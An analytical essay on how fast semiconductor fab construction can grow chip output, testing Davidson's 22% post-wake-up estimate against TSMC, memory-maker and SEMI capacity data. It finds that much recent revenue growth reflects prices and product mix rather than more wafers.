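# How fast chip production has grown by building fabs, and how fast it could grow after an AI takeoff

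## What is measured: fabs, chips and dollars spent on compute

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Chips do the computation behind artificial intelligence (AI). The world can get more of that computation from better chips, which come from research and design, or from more chips. Making more chips than existing fabs can produce requires more and larger fabs.

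The supply of chips limits how many AI systems anyone can train and run, so how fast building fabs can raise chip output matters for AI forecasts. The best-known estimate comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson guessed that building fabs could raise output by about 22% a year once governments and companies are investing as hard as they can. His figure is formally a growth rate of dollars, as are many of the relevant historical records, and dollars are an unreliable proxy for chips.

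### From a blank wafer to a working server

A fab builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. Machines coat the wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch away the unwanted material, and repeat the process dozens of times. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangular dies, which are chips without their casing. The number of usable dies per wafer depends on their size and on the yield, the share that work. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it could hold at most 88 large AI processors of 800 square millimetres each. The usable number is lower because some dies would extend past the wafer's round edge and others have defects.

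The industry measures a fab's capacity in wafers per month, but wafers differ in size. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, reports its capacity in "12-inch equivalent" wafers. This adjusts for area, so an 8-inch wafer counts as four-ninths of a 12-inch one. TSMC's annual report for 2025 gives its capacity as more than 17 million of these wafers a year, or about 1.4 million a month. Counting fabs would be much cruder, because the fourteen that TSMC lists range from a single 6-inch plant to four giant 12-inch complexes.

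An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models in data centres. These chips are the most expensive item in a data centre, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Making one takes more than one kind of factory. For example, Nvidia designs the processor, and TSMC makes the die in a leading-edge fab. SK hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its own memory fabs by stacking several memory dies. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory close together so that data can pass quickly between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then build the packaged chips into servers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The chips provide usable computing power only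 once a data centre has powered up the servers.

The scarcest input in this chain limits the number of finished AI chips. If processor fabs doubled their production while the supply of HBM rose by 20%, the number of finished chips could rise by only 20%, unless designers used less memory per chip. Packaging is a particular bottleneck because one company dominates it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, puts TSMC's share at roughly 90%. So "building fabs" must include building memory fabs and packaging plants.

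### Splitting growth in compute into two parts

Engineers count computing work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. The computing power that the world buys in a year equals the dollars it spends multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add:

*growth in total compute = growth in dollars spent on compute + growth in FLOP per dollar*

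Davidson gives the recent growth of FLOP per dollar as about 25% a year. If dollars spent grew at 22%, total compute would grow at 47%. (His full model also tracks better software and the share of the world's chips that goes into the largest training run. Neither affects how many chips there are.)

The identity holds as accounting whatever happens to prices. But how much of the growth came from new factories is hard to tell, because dollars spent can rise without any factory producing more. Davidson's way of handling this depends on two of his terms.

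Takeoff is the period in which AI capabilities improve much faster than before. Davidson measures it from when AI could readily take over 20% of all cognitive work to when it could readily take over all of it, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and that organisations could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does those tasks now. The median takeoff in his simulations lasts about three years.

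Wake-up is when governments, militaries and large technology companies realize how valuable AI is and start investing as fast as they can. In Davidson's model, it happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which is before takeoff begins. Until then, chipmakers build what they expect to sell. Davidson argues in the full *Takeoff speeds report* that after wake-up, buyers would take almost any number of chips, so production would be limited by how quickly the industry can design and manufacture them.

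He therefore treats "dollars spent on compute" as the number of chips and "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip. He attributes all growth in the number of chips to expanded production and all growth in FLOP per chip to research. He knowingly ignores the rise in the price of a given chip that a shortage would cause.

If a shortage doubles the price of a chip and nothing else changes, spending doubles, FLOP per dollar halves, and total compute stays the same. In Davidson's terms, the number of chips and the work each chip does are both unchanged. Both methods give the correct total compute, but someone who treated growth in spending as growth in chip production would conclude that production had doubled. Better products cause a milder form of the same error. If a new chip does twice the work of its predecessor and costs 30% more, and the factory makes as many as before, spending rises 30% and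 FLOP per dollar rises 54%.

Ignoring scarcity prices seems defensible to me only as a short-run simplification. High prices eventually bring more chips because they pay for fabs, but the fabs arrive years after the money. The question here is how fast yearly chip output can physically grow when willingness to pay is no longer the limit. Davidson lists a version of it among his open questions, asking how long it would take to double yearly output if people were willing to spend trillions of dollars on it. He counts new fabs and better use of existing ones, but not gains from better chip designs.

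### How dollars rise without a new fab

For a chipmaker the split looks like this:

*revenue = wafers × revenue per wafer*

TSMC's revenue in 2025 was $122.4 billion, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC Delivers Record 2025 Revenue and Profit*. It shipped 15.02 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers, according to *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026), a page on the financial-data site Stock Analysis. That is about $8,150 per wafer, which slightly overstates the price because the revenue includes packaging and other services. Wafer shipments can grow for a while without construction, since TSMC had capacity for more than 17 million, though no company runs every line at its limit all year.

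Revenue per wafer can vary more, most obviously because prices change. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) give an unusually clear example. The company's revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and the type of memory used in HBM, rose 74% in a single quarter. The number of bits it shipped rose by a mid-single-digit percentage, while prices rose by a percentage in the mid-60s, partly because the mix of products shifted toward more expensive ones. Using revenue as a proxy for production would have overstated growth by a factor of ten or more.

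Micron's margins are further evidence of this. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, rose from 57% to 75% in that quarter. Revenue rose from $13.7 billion to $23.9 billion, but the goods it sold cost about $6 billion to make in both quarters. Three months later, Micron forecast a quarter with revenue of about $50 billion and a margin of about 86%, which implies production costs of only about $7 billion.

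TSMC is a milder example. Its gross margin rose from 56.1% in 2024 to 59.9% in 2025, according to TelecomLead, while its revenue in US dollars rose 35.9%, so its production costs rose about 24%. Revenue may have grown faster than costs partly because of real efficiency gains, since a fab that runs closer to full capacity spreads its fixed costs over more wafers. Exchange rates also affect the growth figure, as revenue rose only 31.6% in Taiwan dollars that year.

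More expensive manufacturing processes also raise revenue per wafer. The industry labels process generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. A newer process generally needs more steps and more expensive machines for each wafer. Customers pay more per wafer and get better chips, but this doesn't increase the number of wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC got 28% of its wafer revenue from its 3-nanometre process and 35% from its 5-nanometre process.

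Revenue also rises when a company shifts from cheap products to expensive ones. For example, a hypothetical company that sells ten old-process wafers at $3,000 each and ten advanced ones at $15,000 each earns $180,000. If it re-equips part of its plant to sell eight old ones and twelve advanced ones, revenue rises 13% to $204,000, on the same twenty wafers. Something similar has been happening at TSMC, where processes of 7 nanometres and below brought in 69% of wafer revenue in 2024 and 74% in 2025. This shift does increase the supply of advanced wafers, which AI chips need, but the increase comes partly from wafers that would otherwise have gone into other products, and it can continue only until there are no other products left to displace.

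In all of these examples, dollar figures grew faster than the number of wafers. In a glut the error reverses, because prices fall and revenue can shrink even in a year when fabs produce more than ever.

### Yearly and instantaneous growth

Davidson's growth rates are instantaneous, while companies and statisticians nearly always report growth from one year to the next. A quantity growing continuously at an instantaneous rate *g* multiplies by *e^(gt)* in *t* years, where *e* is about 2.718. It grows by *e^g* − 1 in one year, which is always more than *g*, and doubles in 0.693/*g* years. The rates below are Davidson's central guess for chip output after wake-up and the bounds beyond which he would be surprised.

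| Instantaneous rate | Growth over one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 6.9 years |
| 22% | 25% | 3.2 years |
| 40% | 49% | 1.7 years |

The difference between yearly and instantaneous growth rates matters little at low rates but can mislead at high ones. TSMC's revenue grew 35.9% in 2025, which corresponds to an instantaneous rate of about 31%, and this is the figure to compare with Davidson's 22%. Instantaneous rates can also be added exactly, so 22% and 25% make 47%. The equivalent yearly rates, 25% and 28%, have to be compounded, which gives 60%.

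### Yearly output and the installed stock

A fab adds to the flow of chips, the number the industry makes in a year. AI developers run their systems on the stock, all the chips installed and working. When the flow has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the stock grows at the same rate, so Davidson doesn't distinguish between them in his main text. This simplification fails when the flow suddenly speeds up, which he expects wake-up to cause.

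If yearly output has long grown at 6% and its growth rate jumps overnight to 22%, the stock of chips still grows at 6% on the first day, because that day's production is no larger than it would have been anyway. How the stock's growth rate changes after that depends on how quickly old chips go out of use.

If no chip ever retires, a long run of 6% yearly growth in output leaves a stock of 1/0.06, or 16.7 times yearly output. If output is 1 when its growth switches to 22% a year, it reaches 3.0 after five years. By then the factories have added 9.1 to the stock, raising it to 25.8. The stock is growing at 3.0/25.8, or about 12% a year, which is less than halfway from 6% to 22%.

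If owners retire 20% of the stock each year, fewer old chips accumulate, and the stock at the switch is only 1/(0.06 + 0.20), or 3.8, times yearly output. Five years later, it has grown to 7.7 times the yearly output at the switch. New production then adds 39% a year and retirement removes 20%, so the stock grows at about 19%. Its growth catches up with production's quickly because recent output makes up most of the stock. When Davidson converts an estimate of yearly production into a stock, he assumes the stock is only twice yearly output, which would shorten the lag further.

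He applies the same arithmetic to research. If yearly spending on chip research goes from growing 5% a year to growing 17%, the growth rate of cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%. His simulations include this lag, which he reports makes takeoff slightly slower.

The lag is significant, though, compared with a takeoff of about three years. Three years after the switch in the example, the stock is growing at 9% if none of it retires and at 16% if a fifth retires each year, and yearly output has not quite doubled. Chipmakers would have a head start because wake-up comes before takeoff begins. The length of that head start depends on how quickly AI goes from automating 6% of cognitive tasks to 20%.

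## Sales and investment records of the chip industry

Two of the records that Davidson considered are revenue series. The first is semiconductor revenue, the combined sales of all the world's chipmakers, which he said grew 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2020. He thought the higher rate might be closer to what the industry can manage when demand is strong, though it might also reflect a burst of demand that supply never matched. The 18% looks like a mistake, because world chip sales fell by about 12% in 2019 and were still below their 2018 level in 2020. It did not affect his average of 22%, because he treated the series as only very weak evidence for growth of 5–20% a year and left it out of that average.

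The second series is TSMC's revenue, which grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. Davidson trusted it more because the whole industry's growth mostly measures demand in ordinary years. A single firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, even when total demand is flat, so TSMC's record gives a better idea of how fast a chipmaker can expand when it has the orders.

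But TSMC can also hire experienced staff from its rivals, which, as Davidson points out, the industry as a whole cannot do. The industry also can't grow by taking market share from rivals, as TSMC did in 2025. TSMC estimates that its market, which it defines as all chip manufacturing except memory plus packaging, testing and related work, grew 16% that year to $305 billion. Its share of that market rose from 34% to 40%. In instantaneous terms, market growth explains about 15 points of TSMC's 31% growth that year, and the larger share explains the other 16. The rest of the market grew by only about 6%, though some of those rivals could perhaps have grown faster with more orders.

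Davidson also noted that TSMC's capital spending was on course to grow 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, which suggested to him that the company was producing more rather than mainly charging more. But its workforce had grown only 8% a year since 2009, and he doubted that output could grow 30% a year for very long without faster hiring. TSMC had more than 90,000 employees at the end of 2025. If staff had to grow in step with output, output growth of 22% a year would require another 90,000 employees in just over three years. Hiring that many would take almost nine years if the workforce grew 8% a year.

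### The same series in 2026

Chip revenue has since grown far faster than in any period Davidson considered. World sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1% from the previous quarter, according to *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026). That was about 2.5 times the $208.4 billion reported for the same quarter a year earlier in *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 15.8% from Q2 to Q3* (2025), a release from SIA, the US industry's trade association.

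World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), which compiles these figures, expects sales of $1,803 billion for all of 2026, up from $796 billion in 2025. It forecasts $2,599 billion for 2027, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026).

One such year is enough to change a long-run growth rate. World chip sales were about $550 billion in 2021 and grew about 9% a year through 2025. Including the forecast for 2026 raises the average since 2021 to 24% a year, which is close to Davidson's estimate but does not confirm it.

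Memory accounts for 79% of the expected increase in the whole market. WSTS expects memory sales to rise from $230 billion to $1,023 billion in 2026, and attributes the rise to both demand from AI data centres and higher average selling prices. Sales of everything else would rise about 38%.

The timing also shows that new fabs can have contributed little. In late 2025 WSTS expected sales of $975 billion in 2026, according to DQIndia's *Global semiconductor market approaches $1 trillion in 2026* (2025). By June it had raised its forecast to $1,510 billion, according to Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu* (2026). Chipmakers could not have built fabs within the year in response to a boom that the industry's own statisticians had not foreseen. The extra $828 billion must have come from higher prices, a more expensive mix of products, and fabs that already existed or were nearly finished. Shipments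 of blank silicon wafers grew only 13.4% by area over the year to the third quarter, according to SEMI (2026), the trade association for chip equipment and materials suppliers.

TSMC's revenue has grown less sharply. In January 2026 the company expected its revenue to grow nearly 30% that year (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). By October it had raised its forecast to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), which would bring revenue to about $176 billion. TSMC's capital spending was $40.9 billion in 2025 (*TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2026), and its budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, about 50% more.

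Nvidia had the fastest growth in this part of the record, reporting revenue of about $130.5 billion for the financial year to January 2025, 114% more than the year before. Most of it came from data centres. This growth is a poor guide to how fast fabs can expand, because Nvidia owns no fabs and can grow by buying capacity that would otherwise have made chips for phones or laptops. Davidson similarly excluded the AI chip market's growth of roughly 30% a year because he thought AI chips were probably displacing other chips.

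The table converts all of these figures to instantaneous rates so that they can be compared with Davidson's.

| Series | Rates that Davidson used | More recent rate |
|---|---|---|
| World chip sales | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 82% (2026, forecast) |
| World chip sales without memory | – | 32% (2026, forecast) |
| TSMC revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 36% (2026, forecast) |
| TSMC capital spending | 35% (2018–22) | 42% (2026, middle of budget) |
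| Nvidia revenue | – | 76% (financial year to January 2025) |

### How much of TSMC's growth was more wafers

TSMC publishes the number of wafers it ships, so its revenue growth can be split into growth in wafers shipped and growth in revenue per wafer. The table shows this split for 2025, based on TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), with wafers again counted in 12-inch equivalents.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth over one year | Instantaneous rate |
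|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90.08 billion | $122.42 billion | 35.9% | 30.7% |
| Wafers shipped | 12.91 million | 15.02 million | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Revenue per wafer | $6,978 | $8,149 | 16.8% | 15.5% |

So about half of the growth in 2025 came from shipping more wafers, and about half from earning more on each one.

TSMC's gross margins imply that production costs rose from about $3,060 per wafer to about $3,270, or 7%, while revenue per wafer rose 17%. Newer, more expensive processes therefore explain only part of the increase in revenue per wafer, unless fuller production lines offset some of their cost. Packaging barely affects this calculation, since it brought in only about 8% of revenue in 2025, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls.

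More than half of the increase in TSMC's wafer shipments from 2023 to 2025 came from running existing lines closer to full. Shipments grew 25% over those two years, from 12.0 million wafers in 2023. Capacity grew 6% in 2024 and was planned to grow 4% in 2025, according to TSMC's annual report for 2024.

The gap between growth in revenue and growth in wafer shipments is much wider when measured from 2022, the last year before a slump in orders. TSMC shipped about 15.3 million wafers that year and had revenue of about $76 billion. By 2025 its revenue was 61% higher but it was shipping slightly fewer wafers, so all of the growth came from higher revenue per wafer.

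TSMC's record weakens Davidson's inference from capital spending. The company spent $40.9 billion in 2025, a year in which it planned to add only about 4% to its capacity. Some of that money was for fabs that will open later, so it will eventually add more capacity than the 4% suggests. But much of TSMC's investment goes toward making wafers more advanced rather than making more of them, and Davidson counts the resulting improvement in chips separately, under FLOP per dollar. For AI, the number of advanced wafers matters more than the total, and it has grown faster.

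The same pattern seems to have continued in 2026. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion and its gross margin was 66.4%, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Revenue was 53% higher than in the average quarter of 2025, while production costs were only about 28% higher. Cost growth is also an imperfect measure of output, because wafers made on the new 2-nanometre process cost more to produce.

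### Shortages, gluts and cautious investment

Chipmakers have good reason to doubt that a boom will last. Fabs take years to build, so those ordered during a shortage may open after demand has weakened. By then companies have already spent most of the money, and it makes sense to keep the fabs running as long as chip prices cover materials, power and staff. Prices fall, companies cut investment, and a few years later the industry is short of capacity again. Customers make the swings larger by stockpiling chips when they fear a shortage, then buying less while they use up their stock.

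Memory has the most violent cycles because one company's memory chips can often replace another's, so no supplier can hold its price for long when there is a surplus. Even a small imbalance between supply and demand can have a large effect. Goldman Sachs estimated that supply in 2026 would fall short of demand by 4.9% for DRAM, 5.1% for HBM and 4.2% for the flash memory used in storage, according to 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026). These were the widest gaps since 2011, but they are small compared with the expected 345% rise in memory revenue. If such small shortages can raise revenue that much, memory makers also have to worry about the effect of a small surplus.

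TSMC is better protected from downturns because it sells to many markets, and a bad year in one often coincides with a good year in another. In 2025 it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Even so, its wafer shipments fell by about a fifth in 2023, when customers were using up stockpiled chips. It cut capital spending from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years, so the 35% growth rate Davidson measured did not last beyond the period he studied. If TSMC spends the midpoint of its 2026 budget range, its capital spending will have grown only about 13% a year since 2022.

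High prices today are not enough to justify a new fab. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and takes three years to build. It then earns $5 billion a year above its running costs while the boom lasts, and $1 billion a year afterwards. If the boom continues for seven years after the company decides to build, the fab has four good years and recovers its cost. If the boom ends after four years, the fab has one good year and needs another fifteen to earn back the rest. Its equipment would probably be obsolete long before then. The company's decision therefore depends on how long it expects the boom to last, which is harder to judge than current demand.

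The current boom could end for several reasons. One market analyst, quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), said that chipmakers would quickly be affected if their biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or because AI laboratories slowed the development of new models. TSMC expects the chip market excluding memory to grow about 10% a year through 2030, so it will not build enough capacity for 22% growth, even if it physically could.

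### Could buyers simply pay for more fabs?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argue in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025) that money could overcome this caution. They describe a "fab capex overhang", meaning that fabs cost very little compared with what buyers already pay for AI hardware.

Their main calculation starts from TSMC's capital spending, which they put at $150 billion over five years, or an average of $30 billion a year. They attribute 20% of TSMC's capacity to Nvidia, so Nvidia's share of the cost is $6 billion a year. They compare this with the roughly $200 billion of revenue they expected Nvidia to earn in 2025, which is about 33 times as much. They also estimate that Nvidia's earnings for that year alone could cover three years of TSMC's entire capital spending.

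These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because $6 billion is far less than it costs to make Nvidia's products. It leaves out the fabs' running costs, the memory and the servers. Patel and Dean themselves estimate that TSMC earned about $30 billion from AI in 2025. On the other hand, the 20% share comes from estimates of how much of TSMC's revenue is from AI. Advanced wafers cost more than others, so Nvidia's share of the wafers is probably smaller, which would widen the gap. The gap is still large after these corrections. Nvidia's revenue in the financial year to January 2025 was more than four times what TSMC spent on all its plant and equipment in 2024.

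Patel and Dean suggest that buyers could use some of this money to take over the suppliers' risk. They apply this to the makers of power equipment, who remember expanding for a surge in electricity demand in the early 2000s, only for demand to collapse. Such companies normally need decades of sales to justify a new factory, but buyers could pay them enough to recover the cost in a couple of years. In the example above, if buyers paid enough to raise the fab's earnings from $5 billion to $20 billion a year, a single good year would cover its cost, so the company would no longer need to believe that the boom will last.

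TSMC's accounts support the claim that money does not limit construction. In 2025 its operations generated NT$2.3 trillion in cash, and it spent NT$1.3 trillion of that on plant and equipment. If it had paid no dividend, it could have invested about three-quarters more without borrowing. Its budget did not seem to limit construction in 2026 either. TSMC had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, so it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last quarter to reach even the bottom of its budgeted range, compared with $13.8 billion in the third. However, large payments may fall late in the year.

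Across the industry, chipmakers bought $48.8 billion of manufacturing equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, according to a second SEMI release (2026). Chip sales grew much faster, so equipment purchases fell from about 16% of sales to about 9%. Memory makers in particular now have far more income to invest than they had a year ago.

TSMC's stated reasons for restraint mostly concern demand and profit. In October 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said the company was planning prudently for 2027, although management said demand for AI chips far exceeded supply. He cited economic uncertainty and rising component costs, which were hurting consumer markets, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). On an earlier call that year, TSMC committed to profitable growth and a steadily rising dividend. A company with those aims will expand less than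 it could. Guaranteed orders or advance payment would resolve most of these concerns, and buyers would presumably offer both if wake-up happens as Davidson imagines.

SK hynix and Micron have sold all the HBM they can make in 2026, and some customers are already reserving supply for 2027 and 2028, according to 凤凰网. Báo Mới reports that many people in the industry think such long-term agreements are keeping the market stable. These contracts reduce the supplier's risk, as long as customers can still pay if the boom ends.

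TSMC is also expanding at least some of its capacity quickly. Wei said on the October call that the company was expanding at an unprecedented speed, with nearly 25 construction projects under way, and that it had no intention of leaving business to others. 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会：Q4营收指引超预期6%* that its plans for the next few years include 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and another five or six abroad. TSMC had also just added a 3-nanometre fab to those plans in response to strong demand. That fab should begin volume production in the first half of 2028, too late to relieve a shortage in 2027, even though TSMC has plenty of cash and is eager to build.

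TSMC has said that it foresees no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. But companies plan around the equipment, sites and workers available, so this statement doesn't establish how much more TSMC could build if a customer offered to pay for everything. A commenter on Patel and Dean's essay made a related objection, that their figures cannot show whether the fabs already planned will be enough to meet demand.

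The overhang argument suggests that chip buyers could finance fabs directly. The closest thing to a real test is Terafab, a large chip plant that Elon Musk, a chip buyer, plans to build and is prepared to finance. TSMC has discussed using some of the plant's capacity. The two sides had not agreed on how to cooperate by October 2026, but Wei set one condition, that TSMC must operate the fab. Musk can pay for the building and its machines, but he would still depend on TSMC for people who know how to run them.

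## Wafer capacity: more fabs, larger fabs and the share given to AI chips

Revenue can double without any increase in wafer output, so physical capacity is better evidence of how fast the industry builds. The trade association SEMI, which tracks capacity plant by plant, estimates that the world's capacity to process wafers grows about 5–7% a year and capacity for the most advanced chips about 14%. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown much faster, by about 150% a year, partly because AI chips use only a small share of the world's wafers.

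### How SEMI counts capacity

SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) is a database of 1,612 plants and production lines, including 150 that have yet to start volume production. Analysts record each one's wafer size, products, process generation, spending and monthly capacity. They track it from planning to closure and assign each future plant a probability of starting. Their information comes from company filings, investor presentations, spending plans and production schedules, and they fill the gaps with their own estimates.

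They also check the results against equipment sales, which SEMI compiles from suppliers' monthly figures. Equipment sales are a good check on chipmakers' spending, but not on their wafer capacity. The entries change quickly. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) covers 424 plants and lines, and analysts had revised the entries for 163 of them since the early June edition.

SEMI gives wafer diameters in millimetres. A 12-inch wafer is 300 mm wide and has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch wafer, which is 200 mm wide. The table combines several SEMI figures to show where the world's capacity is.

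| Wafer size | Plants and lines, including future ones | Wafers per month, 2026 | In 200 mm equivalents | Share of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm | 424 | 9.7 million | 21.8 million | 65% |
| 200 mm | about 350 | 7.9 million | 7.9 million | 23% |
| Other sizes | about 840 | – | 4 million | 12% |

The 200 mm row comes from SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026). The last row is the world total minus the two large sizes. SEMI expected the total to reach 30 million wafers a month in 2024, according to the list of releases in its *Fab Related Articles*, and applying its growth forecasts for 2025 and 2026 gives 33.7 million. These totals must be in 200 mm equivalents, because the two large sizes together come to only 17.6 million actual wafers a month even in 2026. The last row has more than half of the world's plants but only about an eighth of the capacity.

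Fabs process fewer wafers than they have capacity for. In the third quarter of 2026, suppliers shipped 3,756 million square inches of blank silicon wafers, according to SEMI, enough for 11.4 million 300 mm wafers a month. World capacity is about 15 million a month, so fabs were using roughly 76% of it, up from 71% a year earlier. These percentages are rough, since customers also stockpile blank wafers and some fabs use materials other than silicon. But the increase helps explain how wafer shipments could grow 13.4% in a year when capacity grew about 5%. Using the remaining capacity could provide a one-time increase in output of at most another 30% or so.

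### Capacity growth since 2024

SEMI's growth forecasts are below, converted to instantaneous rates for comparison with Davidson's 22%. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are also forecasts, made in June 2024.

| Capacity | Period | Growth over one year | Instantaneous rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wafer sizes | 2024 | 6% | 5.8% |
| All wafer sizes | 2025 | 7% | 6.8% |
| All wafer sizes | 2026 | 5% | 4.9% |
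| All wafer sizes | 2027 | 6% | 5.8% |
| 200 mm | 2026 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 mm | 2026 | 7% | 6.8% |
| 300 mm | 2027–29 | about 8% | 7.7% |
| 7 nm and below | 2024–28 | 14% | 13.1% |

All of these rates are below Davidson's estimate. But chipmakers chose them while worrying about a glut, so they aren't an upper limit. SEMI expects spending on 300 mm equipment to fall 6% in 2030, so it is forecasting an ordinary cycle rather than unlimited demand for chips.

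The last row matters most for AI. It comes from a June release by SEMI (2025), which defined advanced capacity as capacity for processes of 7 nanometres and below. TSMC uses the same cut-off, according to Tom's Hardware. SEMI expected this capacity to grow 69%, from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028 (the rounded figures give 65%). It expected total 300 mm capacity to grow 7% a year over the same period, to 11.1 million wafers a month, so advanced lines would still be about an eighth of the total.

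Advanced capacity rises about 15% in 2025, to 982,000 wafers a month, and 18% in 2026, to 1.16 million. Growth then slows to 10 or 11% a year. The industry adds capacity for 132,000 wafers a month in 2025, 178,000 in 2026, and an average of 120,000–140,000 a year over the following two years.

Yearly spending on advanced equipment nearly doubles over the same four years, from $26 billion to more than $50 billion. But the capacity added each year hardly grows, because so much of the money goes toward more difficult processes, where each wafer of capacity costs more to add. Capacity for 2 nm and below rises from under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to over 500,000 in 2028, which is most of the increase in advanced capacity.

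This forecast is more than a year old, and chipmakers have since raised their spending plans sharply. SEMI has raised its 2027 capacity forecast for logic chips and processors, so 14% may be too low.

### A forecast from before the AI boom

In March 2023, when chip demand was weak, SEMI (2023) forecast that 300 mm capacity would reach 9.6 million wafers a month in 2026. The June 2025 release forecasts 11.1 million in 2028, which implies 9.7 million in 2026 if capacity grows at a steady 7% a year. The newest edition also puts growth in 2026 at 7%. The 2023 forecast, made more than three years ahead and before most of the AI boom, therefore seems to have been off by about 1%.

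Revenue forecasts were much less accurate, even over a much shorter period. WSTS has raised its forecast for 2026 by 85% since late 2025. Capacity is easier to forecast because companies have already planned most of the fabs that will be running in three years. The capacity forecasts may also have been accurate partly by luck, because the 2023 slump delayed some projects and the AI boom sped up others.

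Spending forecasts have changed much more than capacity forecasts. In October 2025, SEMI (2025) expected chipmakers to spend $116 billion on 300 mm equipment in 2026. By April, SEMI (2026) had raised this to $133 billion, and the latest figure is $149 billion. The forecast for total spending in 2026–28 has risen from $374 billion to about $515 billion.

Forecast capacity for 2028 has risen from 11.1 million to perhaps 11.3 million wafers a month, if the 2026 level is right and growth then rises to 8% a year. An extra $140 billion would therefore add only about 2% to capacity by 2028. Some of the late spending will add wafers only after that, but the increase is still far smaller than one would expect by extrapolating from the spending.

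### Memory spending without memory wafers

The gap between growth in spending and growth in wafer capacity is clearest in memory. In June 2026 SEMI (2026) expected spending on 300 mm memory equipment to grow 19% a year from 2024 to 2029, reaching almost $80 billion. It expected spending of $52 billion in 2026, 29% more than in 2025. Yet it expected capacity to rise only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. That is growth of 2.4%, although because the figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 5%.

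If the $52 billion paid only for capacity to make an extra 100,000 wafers a month, each additional wafer per month would cost $520,000. The same calculation for all 300 mm fabs in 2026 gives about $235,000, so memory makers must be spending much of the money on something other than adding wafer capacity.

SEMI attributes the slow growth to technology migration and process complexity. When a company moves a line to a newer process, it replaces some of the machines and loses production during the changeover. The new process also has more steps, so a fab of the same size can finish fewer wafers, and the company has to buy more machines just to maintain its capacity. However, each new wafer usually stores more data.

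So memory output will grow faster than wafer capacity, because each wafer will hold more data. In Davidson's scheme, the extra data per wafer counts as an improvement in chips, and the money that paid for it counts as spending on chip research rather than fab construction. Equipment records don't separate the two kinds of spending. They also don't show how many wafers the industry could add if it stopped upgrading and spent everything on copies of its existing fabs. Some companies might do that after wake-up, when speed would matter more than cost.

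### More fabs, larger fabs and larger wafers

Growth in wafer capacity has had three sources, which multiply:

*silicon area per month = number of fabs × wafers per fab × area per wafer*

Long-run data on the number of fabs is patchy. In 2015 SEMI expected the world to have more than 850 volume fabs in 2017. Its database for 2026 has 1,462 existing plants and lines. The difference works out to growth of about 6% a year, but the true rate was probably lower because the newer count also includes research and pilot lines.

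The data are better for 300 mm fabs. According to SEMI, 258 were in operation in March 2023, and companies planned to open another 82 by the end of 2026. If all of them opened on time, the number of fabs grew about 7% a year, which is as fast as capacity has been growing. The growth in capacity would then come entirely from more fabs, not larger ones. But new fabs start with low production and take time to fill with machines, so the recent openings will lower the average capacity per fab for a while.

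The number of fab openings varies widely from year to year. Thirteen 300 mm fabs or lines begin operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 대호황에 반도체 장비투자 쑥…올해 1490억달러*. These would add about 4% and 7% to the number in operation.

The boom has not yet visibly increased the number of new projects. In January 2025 SEMI expected 18 fabs of all sizes to start construction that year. It now expects 20 starts for 300 mm fabs alone in 2026, and 18 in 2027. But 박 reports that construction spending grows 23% in 2026 and 33% in 2027, so the typical project is probably becoming larger or more expensive. The 2027 count may also rise as companies announce more plans.

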